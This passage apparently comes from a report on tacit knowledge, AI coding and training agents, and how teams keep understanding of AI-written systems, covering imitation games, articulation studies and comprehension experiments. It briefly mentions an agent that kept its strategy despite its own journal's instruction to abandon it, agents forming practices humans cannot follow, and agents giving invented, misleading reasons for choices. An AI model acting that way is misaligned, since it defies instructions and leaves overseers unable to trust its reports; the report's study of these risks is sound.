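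In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still gave the standard answer. It later answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne suggest that it had picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that its developers had added the answer by hand.

In April 2025 they tried a new version in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models they asked recommended switching to B. Ten people gave usable answers, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. A survivor who does would win a goat two times in three by keeping A and one time in three by switching to B. One person asked for box C, which would be the best choice if the host allowed it.

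The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite fair. The people had just been told the standard solution, so they may have taken a mention of the apocalypse as a hint. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 replies, and the models are now well over a year old.

A bigger problem is that Collins and Thorne's explanation is hard to refute. They expect models to solve the new puzzle within a year or two, and would attribute that to people having discussed it. Yet Collins had tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably no one had published that version, and Collins and Thorne admit that ChatGPT's success "remains a puzzle". A better test would be to write a hundred such puzzles, keep them secret and try them on each new generation of models. If the scores rose, discussion of those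 puzzles could not be the reason.

### Fluency without practice

Collins's other work gives some reason to expect more from machines. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any physics, and by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical arguments. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialism's language gained by talking with its members. Someone who can also do the work has contributory expertise.

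Collins and Evans explain the idea with the example of a talking lion. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins thought this was because most of the lion's friends would have lions' bodies and interests. A lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to speak about chairs as we do, although it could not sit on one. A group needs both language and practice to develop a way of life, but an individual can come to understand it through language alone.

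Their boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that such a person could match a practitioner in any test that involves only language. They tested this with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. In the best-known case, reported by *Nature* in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions in writing. Of nine physicists who compared the answers, seven could not decide and two picked Collins as the physicist.

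Other games suggest that hearing an ability discussed matters more than having it. Colour-blind people, who hear others discuss colours all their lives, could usually pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, who seldom hear it discussed, could not pass as having it. In 2007 Collins and Evans tested blind people pretending to see. They expected the hypothesis to fail and were surprised when it did not.

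If talk alone can teach someone to understand a practice, then an agent's lack of a body is no barrier to understanding, and Collins's case depends on whether anything available to an agent counts as talk. But conversation doesn't teach a person to carry out the practice. Collins and Evans also call interactional expertise parasitic, because a person's fluency would fade or become distorted without continued contact with practitioners. An agent that had learned only from its team's talk would therefore depend on the team continuing to work and talk.

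Training models is unusual because an agent can do much of the practical work, including writing the scripts, starting the runs and reading the graphs. Collins never did the equivalent work on a detector.

### Whether a team's messages count as talk

Collins and Thorne treat email and texting as a continuation of conversation once people know each other from meeting face to face. By that standard, a training team's daily messages are conversation for the engineers who write them, but it is less clear that they are for an agent that has never met anyone.

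They nearly grant the point, since they can imagine placing a model in a group of physicists, where it would pick up understanding as Collins did. But they think that, like Collins, it would lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They say this limits Collins's ability to judge as the physicists do, even though he understands their field. A person can evidently pass the imitation game on technical questions and still be unsure which papers to ignore.

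Whether an agent's training amounts to a general apprenticeship is open to dispute. The agent was trained on textbooks and has practised many tasks, but Collins and Thorne would object that it took in its material haphazardly, whereas people learn in a structured order, from family to school to specialism.

The messages are also incomplete. Some of the advice about loss spikes that Marin trusted most came privately, so an agent that read only the public discussion would have missed it. Hivemind, which lets assistants search one another's records, has the same limit because it holds only what people have typed.

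Memory is another difficulty. Suppose 20 engineers each write 50 messages a day for 250 days, averaging 40 tokens per message. They would produce ten million tokens a year, probably more than an agent could take in at once. The agent would have to work from summaries, which are again written rules, or its developers would have to train it further on the messages.

Reading alone also gives an agent no chance to be corrected. In 2000 Collins took a dissenting scientist's side in an argument with Barry Barish, the director of the American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. They disagreed about whether Barish understood the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors a hundred times longer. Barish explained why he thought the remaining work was engineering, and Collins could learn from his reply how a leading physicist judged that the evidence was enough. An agent in a team's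 channel would need to make its own claims, and the engineers would need to bother to tell it when it was wrong.

### Concepts that models could not pass on

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to measure which concepts one model can convey to another in words. They gave a model a concept, such as "this joke ends with a surprise", and had it mark texts yes or no. A second model wrote down the rule it inferred from 30 of the marked texts. The first model then applied that rule to new texts. The concept counted as conveyed if the new marks agreed with those the first model would have made under the original instruction.

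They scored this in bits. If yes and no are equally common and the two sets of marks agree on a share a of the texts, the score is

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

which is 0 for a = 0.5 (chance) and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores were generally low. Over 449 of the concepts, a model with about 70 billion weights averaged 0.043 bits, which on this formula corresponds to agreement on only about 62% of texts.

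To see whether size would help, Spangher and colleagues compared 14 open models with between 1.2 and 73 billion weights. For each of 1,270 concepts, they plotted the agreement between each model's marks and the group's consensus against the model's general ability. They compared the result with the level that the best models reached on simple rules a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

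| As models became more able | Concepts | What set them apart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached the level for simple rules | 321 | Patterns in one part of a text | A joke that ends with a surprise |
| Agreement was still rising | 884 | The structure of a whole text | A coherent fictional world |
| Agreement levelled off lower down | 65 | Identity, social groups and things outside the text | A comedian's voice |

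Spangher and colleagues connect the 65 with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. They describe the 65 as mainly about who wrote a text and for whom. In their own classification, though, only 23% fall under identity and social groups, and another 15% depend on something else outside the text. Giving the models examples as well as definitions made little difference.

The concepts themselves do not seem to be the limit. Spangher and colleagues looked for published studies of how well people agree on each of the 65 concepts and found them for 37. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of those (76%). For example, trained annotators judging whom a dark-humour meme was aimed at had a kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two people would agree on half the memes by guessing, a kappa of 0.72 means they agreed on 86% of them.

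Spangher and colleagues therefore call the limits "executor relative". The executor is whatever carries out the instruction, so a concept may be impossible to convey in words to one family of models but not to people or to models trained differently. This resembles Soler and Zwart's advice to say for whom a piece of knowledge is tacit. A concept can also be harder to convey to people than to models. People agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 other concepts for which studies existed, including how funny a joke is.

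The human figures need careful interpretation, because the highest ones come almost entirely from trained coders with a detailed written guide. The coders used written rules successfully, perhaps because they already shared enough of a culture to apply them.

It is also doubtful that the 65 concepts form a distinct set. With other ways of measuring the models' ability, the number that levelled off fell to 12 or rose to 273. When Spangher and colleagues split the test texts in two, only 15 of the 65 levelled off in both halves. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6, reached the level for simple rules on none of the 65, but it did so on only one of 65 comparison concepts. It was more accurate than the group of models on the simple rules, so it may have disagreed with them because it understood the concepts better.

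Many of the failures came from the material the models were judging. Of the 65 concepts, 41 came from humour, and the models had been given short jokes from Reddit, in which nobody could recognise a persona that a comedian keeps up over many works. When Spangher and colleagues used longer published pieces, the average score on these concepts rose from 0.022 to 0.064 bits with one of the models, while the comparison concepts did not improve. Much of this knowledge was relational, meaning that the models lacked it only because nobody had shown them the right material. The remaining evidence gives Collins modest support, but it comes from creative fields far from engineering.

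### A different meaning of "tacit"

Some philosophers say that language models already have tacit knowledge, but they mean something else by it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the definition of the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom a system knows a rule tacitly if the rule is not written anywhere inside it but describes a structure that causes its behaviour. Davies set three conditions:

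- The system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- A single internal structure handles all the cases that share a meaning, such as every question about where the Eiffel Tower is.
- Inputs with the same meaning share some feature that directs them to that structure.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding replies that modern language models place similar words close enough together to process them along the same path.

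Budding's evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed a few of its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to reworded questions and mostly left other facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, editing one would not have affected the others. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and other researchers found that editing weights where the fact did not seem to be stored worked about as well.

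Collins would count the location of the Eiffel Tower as explicit knowledge, since anybody can state it. Budding studies how a model holds what it knows, whereas Collins studies how people pass knowledge on, so Budding can be right even if an agent shares none of its team's standards. Her approach might still help a company find out whether an agent's decisions about loss spikes come from one general habit or from many memorised cases.

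### Copying without putting into words

When people pass on a skill they cannot describe, the learner usually has to spend time with someone who has it, as the Glasgow physicists did with Checkhov. Copying an AI agent's weights can pass on its skill without that contact. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits per second would transfer it in under two minutes.

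In people, explicit knowledge is nearly always easy to transfer and tacit knowledge hard, but an agent's knowledge can be transferred by copying its weights, without anyone learning what rule the agent follows.

| Where the know-how is | Can it be copied exactly? | Can a person read it? | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's judgement | No | No, though she can explain parts of it | Time working with her |
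| An engineer's log | Yes | Yes | Enough training to use it |
| An agent's weights | Yes | No | Suitable computers |
| An agent's notes | Yes | Yes | The ability and the willingness to act on them |

Collins defines explicit knowledge as what people can pass on through strings. A file of model weights is a string, which makes it a difficult case for his definition. He could reply, as he did to Lowney, that a string makes nothing explicit until somebody interprets it. That reply seems right, and it implies that an organisation could back up a skill perfectly without having an explicit account of it.

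An agent's notes do not solve this, even though anyone can read them, because they hold only what the agent recorded, and its behaviour also depends on the weights. In the post-training experiments, an agent kept to its strategy even though its own journal contained an instruction to abandon it. The notes would also be less useful to a company that lost access to the model that wrote them, since another model might use them badly.

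An exact copy is least useful for collective knowledge, because what the group knows changes over time. If a team's idea of sufficient evidence changes between March and October, a copy made in March will still have the March idea. The original will too, unless it keeps learning from the team.

### Practices that agents might form among themselves

Agents that worked mainly with one another might develop standards that people could not follow. No published study appears to show this, so the case for it rests on argument. If a company's agents kept memories from one project to the next, read each other's work and decided among themselves which results to build on, they would have both a practice and a language for discussing it, the two things that Collins and Evans think a group needs to form a way of life. Over many projects, the agents might come to accept certain kinds of evidence and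 distrust others without any of them stating why.

People could read every message between agents and still not know why the agents accepted a result, much as an outsider could read the physicists' messages about a fringe paper without understanding their judgment of it. Collins's example of the lion suggests the gap could be wide. Agents do not get tired, can be copied in the middle of a task and may work on a thousand problems at once, so their interests and habits could differ from ours.

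Collins would probably deny that a set of programs makes a society. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, on philosophical grounds, that collective knowledge exists in a community, that a computer memory they designed contains none of it, and that knowledge passed only among machines is at best like that of animals. They add that a system that improves against an exact test can develop within the limits of that test but not beyond them. This would apply to agents that people judge by a fixed score, but less clearly to agents that judge each other.

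Anyone looking for such practices will have to separate them from shared habits. The four Athanor agents all chose the same dataset within an hour, but they ran on the same model, so they may have had the same preference from the start. A researcher could let two groups of identical agents work apart for some months, then move one agent to the other group without its notes. If its new colleagues rejected its choices at first and it adjusted by working with them, it would be learning a local practice. An engineer who joined one group's discussions for those months might learn it too, as Collins did with the physicists.

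### An imitation game for agents

An imitation game could test whether an agent has absorbed the standards of a human team. The judges would be engineers from the team. Each would read two sets of written answers to the same questions, one from a colleague and one from a contestant, and say which came from the colleague. There would be three kinds of contestant:

- an agent that has only published documents and the team's code
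- the same agent after six months in the team's daily messages, where it could ask questions and be corrected
- an experienced engineer from elsewhere who has read the same messages but taken no part

The judges should ask what the team would do in situations it has not yet discussed, for example which of five odd results it would rerun or which new paper it would ignore. Factual questions would be a poor choice, since the agent might answer them better than the engineers. An editor should give all the answers the same length and tone, because judges may otherwise recognise a machine, or a colleague, by style. The judges should also be able to ask follow-up questions, which Collins's nine judges could not.

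Collins and Evans score such games with an identification ratio:

R = (right − wrong) / all judgements

An undecided judge counts only in the total. If the judges always spot the contestant, R is 1, and if they are guessing, it is around 0. Collins's score was (0 − 2) / 9, or about −0.22, but nine judgements are too few to prove that experts could never have told him apart. If judges had to choose and could spot a contestant three times in four, about 30 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of distinguishing their performance from guessing.

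The comparison with the outside engineer would show how much anyone can learn from the messages alone. To test whether the agent is keeping up with the team or repeating what it once absorbed, the company could save a copy after six months, cut it off from the messages, and run the game again three months later with new questions. If Collins and Evans are right that fluency fades without contact, the judges should spot the disconnected copy more often than the connected one.

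The game depends on judges who learned the work from one another. If agents make most of the decisions for several years, the engineers might learn from them what a good answer is, and a high score would then show only that engineers and agents agree. The company should therefore run the first round, and keep the questions and answers, while its engineers still do the work themselves.

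## Checking what people still understand when agents do the work

The imitation game would show how much an agent has learned from a team. A company also needs to know how much its engineers still understand once agents write most of the code. Programmers began studying a version of this question long before AI could write software, because code often stays in use after the team that wrote it has left.

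### Naur's compiler

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programming mainly produces a theory in the programmers' minds of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how best to fit in a change.

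Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had built a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A supplied the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Several of the extensions group B proposed ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documents discussed them at length. Instead, these extensions added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

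With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had been made that it was useless.

Group B had the written information it needed but did not see where it applied. The later decay is weaker evidence, because Naur doesn't say whether those programmers had read the documents or had enough time to do the work well.

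In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may go on producing useful results for years, until somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. A program stays alive only if newcomers work closely with people who already have the theory. Naur thought that rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

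### Whether records and tests are enough

A new team may not need the original theory of a program if its own theory lets it explain the program and change it safely. Naur allowed that reviving a program would be expensive and might produce a different theory from the original. The makers of Fogbank recovered their process by learning something that the original workers had never known.

Teams can also keep far better records than they could in 1985. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two meetings of researchers and software companies, each with 30 to 40 people. Participants from industry said they were taking more care to keep specifications, the prompts given to agents, and records of what the agents did. A specification that a computer can check is especially useful, because the team can see at once when a change breaks a rule.

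Tests are worse at protecting a design. Suppose a payroll program keeps every kind of pay in one table, which the payslip and pension calculations both use. A newcomer asked to add a bonus puts it directly in the payslip code. The payslips are correct and all the existing tests pass, but the pension calculation never includes the bonus. Someone with the theory of the program would have put the bonus in the table.

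Records can also go out of date. Amazon said that in one of its March 2026 service incidents, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki.

"Strictly impossible" therefore seems too strong, at least for a program that a team can easily run and test. But Naur's example is a good reason to doubt that a team can rely on documents just because they are complete.

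### Understanding that nobody ever had

Naur worried about teams losing their theory of a program. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) adds the case where nobody ever formed one, because an AI tool wrote the code and the engineer accepted it without working out why it was right. Interviewing that engineer before she leaves would not help, because she has no theory to pass on. Ginac defines epistemological debt as the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can currently explain.

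He also describes a theory that is intact but out of date. In his invented example, an engineer designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months, AI tools rewrite much of it, and she reviews and approves every change. When customers are charged twice, she relies on her outdated understanding and goes straight to the check she built to catch repeated payments, but it is working perfectly. The double charges happen because one of the changes gave every retry a new identifier, so her check treats each one as a new payment.

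| What happened to the theory | Who could help now | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The people who had it left | Former staff, if the company can reach them | Advice from them, or a new team working it out again |
| Nobody ever formed it | No one | An engineer working out part of the system without AI |
| The system changed and the theory did not | The engineer, for the older parts | Working through the important changes again herself |

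Ginac proposed the remedies in the last two rows but has not tested them. He thinks ordinary review is not enough, because reading a change is different from working it out. Naur's advice to start afresh also loses its value if an agent does the rewriting, since the company would still have no theory of the new program.

Ginac argues that with earlier kinds of automation, a company had some years in which skilled operators could teach their successors. With AI tools, experts stop working things out at the same time as newcomers do, so there may be no such period. This is plausible, but he offers no data, and he says there is much less evidence of theories becoming outdated than of theories never being formed.

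### A debt that belongs to a team

Storey's idea of cognitive debt concerns the understanding a whole team shares. In a course she taught on starting a business, student teams built software products over the semester. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something unexpected. Storey recounts that the students at first blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

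Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt, which is a lack of written goals, limits and reasons. The students had both. A team can reduce intent debt by writing down its reasons, but Storey thinks it has to do so when it makes the decision, because recovering the reasons later may be impossible.

Her warning signs include changes with unexpected results, engineers who avoid parts of the system, and newcomers who remain confused despite good documentation. A manager could notice all of these without a formal test. However, each could have other causes. A team whose agents make every change might also show none of these signs until the agents are unavailable.

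### Experiments on what people learn

Experimenters have mostly measured what one person learns from an hour or two of work, which is easier than measuring a team's understanding over several months.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could write complete, correct answers to both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on how the library works, what given pieces of code do and how to find errors.

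Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. People who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Those who had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better at learning anyway.

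The quiz tested knowledge of a library, which many people understand and have documented. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing whether people understand their own system. Each of the 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a language model. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted small faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both pieces and in code for the third task that the participants had never seen. The participants had to find these faults, but had not been told in advance that they would.

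| Code | Faults found | Average search | Estimated time per fault | Finds credited to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s | 59.3% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s | n/a |

The unseen code had five faults and the others four, so the fairest comparison is the estimated time per fault, which accounts for differences between people and tasks. By that measure, people understood code they had written with the model much better than code they had never seen, and somewhat less well than code they had written alone. The second difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.043).

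Working with the model also saved about ten minutes of programming per task, but each search for faults took 30 seconds longer. A programmer would have to do about 20 such searches to use up the time saved. With four faults to find, roughly one person in three missed one more fault in the code written with the model. On these figures, the model was well worth using for a short task, unless missing a fault has serious consequences.

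People who copied more of the model's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find faults. Ten participants admitted checking the model's code only superficially, and one described their routine as "tests pass, zap, done".

People who wrote the code themselves had an advantage partly because they remembered its exact text, and that memory would fade in a few months. Each task involved a single function, and participants used a chat model, whereas an agent can do the whole job. Oertel and colleagues expect the gap to grow with larger systems, but they did not test this.

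Two other studies found similar effects. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had people write code with a coding agent and then extend it without help. The agents helped with the first task but left people with a poorer understanding of their code and unprepared to extend it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 14 of the 29 students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 22 of the 26 who had worked without it. The first result is more worrying, because being unable to change a program matters much more than forgetting a line of it.

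AI can help or harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a later test. Their extra gain was about a quarter of what students without AI gained from the same session, and some of it remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes both gains and losses. In one trial, AI raised later scores mainly for people who had asked it for explanations, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

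This fits the patterns that Shen and Tamkin saw, although in all these cases people chose how to use the AI. When an agent writes a system overnight, nobody can ask for explanations along the way. Engineers would have to set aside time to ask afterwards, when they have little immediate reason to.

### What practitioners say

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles, blog posts and reports published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them by people who build software. Many of these writers describe a gap in understanding that stays hidden while the tests pass. One says that repairs that used to take ten minutes can take four hours when nobody understands the system. Others report that reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of code, or that the time saved writing it goes into reviewing it.

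Some people think AI is not the root cause of this loss of understanding. One writes, "It is a human problem that AI amplifies." Another agrees that the problem is old but is alarmed by its scale. Storey holds a similar view, because programmers were copying solutions they did not understand from websites long before language models. History supports them, since the compiler Naur described decayed decades before AI could have been the cause. Understanding may now be lost faster, so a company that never had trouble with the earlier amount could have trouble now.

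Most of the suggested remedies are familiar, such as making smaller changes, working in pairs and writing down the reasons for decisions. A newer one is a comprehension gate, which stops programmers from adding code until they can explain it. In one version, the agent quizzes the programmer first.

Tavantzis and colleagues chose not to count how many writers held each view. People who blog about AI may be unusually keen or worried, and many of the writers were responding to Storey's own post of February 2026. The review is a good source of ideas to test, but it can't show how common the problem is.

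### What an agent leaves behind

An agent can record every command, result and rejected option even during a crisis, when an engineer's log often becomes sparse. But the agent's log may be too long for anyone to read, and it may omit some of the agent's reasons. A writer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues says that anything that existed only in a coding session's context "is simply gone" when the session ends.

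Asking the agent later may not recover those reasons. Another practitioner warns that an AI may invent a confident-sounding reason for a choice, which is worse than admitting ignorance. A newcomer would struggle to tell an invented reason from a real one, because both would fit the code.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent's logs and written reasons let a newcomer explain a system, predict its behaviour and change it. Tavantzis and colleagues leave a closely related question, whether recorded reasons help people modify software, to future research. A company can run such an experiment on its own systems.

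### A handover check

Suppose an agent has spent six months building and maintaining the program that selects documents for a company's training runs. Dana, an experienced engineer from another team, has never worked on it. The company asks her ten questions about its design, such as why it drops documents of fewer than 200 words, or why it removes duplicates before it checks the language. It also asks her to make five changes, such as accepting a new source in an unfamiliar format. Before running each change, she writes down roughly how many documents she expects the program to keep. A change counts only if it works and her forecast was close.

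On the first day she works with only the records: the code, tests, logs and the agent's written reasons. On the second day she works with the agent's help, without having seen her marks from the first.

The ten questions are hard to grade if only the agent made the choices, because the examiner can't use the agent's own account as the answer key. Dana should say what would go wrong if the company reversed a choice, and the examiner should check by reversing it on a small sample. If she says that short documents are mostly menus and cookie notices, the examiner can read a hundred of them. "There was no particular reason" is also a correct answer if reversing the choice makes no difference.

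The scores below are invented. In each pair, the first number is for the ten questions and the second for the five changes.

| Records alone | With the agent | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5 | 9 and 5 | The records are good enough for an engineer like Dana |
| 8 and 1 | 9 and 5 | She can learn the reasons by reading but needs practice with the program |
| 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | The code and tests guide ordinary changes, but nobody can say why the design is right |
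| 3 and 1 | 9 and 5 | The company depends on the agent, and on whoever supplies its model |
| 8 and 4 | 5 and 2 | The agent is misleading her, perhaps with invented reasons |
| 3 and 1 | 4 and 1 | Neither the records nor the agent can supply the understanding |

The case in the third row is easy to mistake for success because the changes work. Problems would arise with a change that the tests do not cover, like the payroll bonus.

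Small differences between scores mean little. If two equally able newcomers each had an even chance on every question, their scores out of ten would differ by two or more about half the time, and by four or more about one time in nine. Dana also has an advantage on the second day from having seen the questions, so a careful company would have another newcomer start with the agent. The scores should stay out of personnel files, because the check is meant to grade the records and because Tavantzis and colleagues warn that people may hide what they don't understand if their employer judges them by such scores.

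If Dana does well only with the agent, the company can test whether she has learned anything by taking the agent away a week later and giving her new questions of the same difficulty. A score of 8 and 4 would mean that she had learned from the agent and the company could train others the same way. If she falls back to 3 and 1, she was only passing on the agent's answers. This test differs from removing one member of an established team because Dana starts with no knowledge of the program, so everything she can do comes from the records or the agent.

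The company should run the check before it needs an urgent change and while the agent is still available. In the last row, the company has the kind of program Naur would have thrown away. An agent could write a replacement quickly, but Dana would understand it no better than the old program unless she worked out at least its main parts herself.
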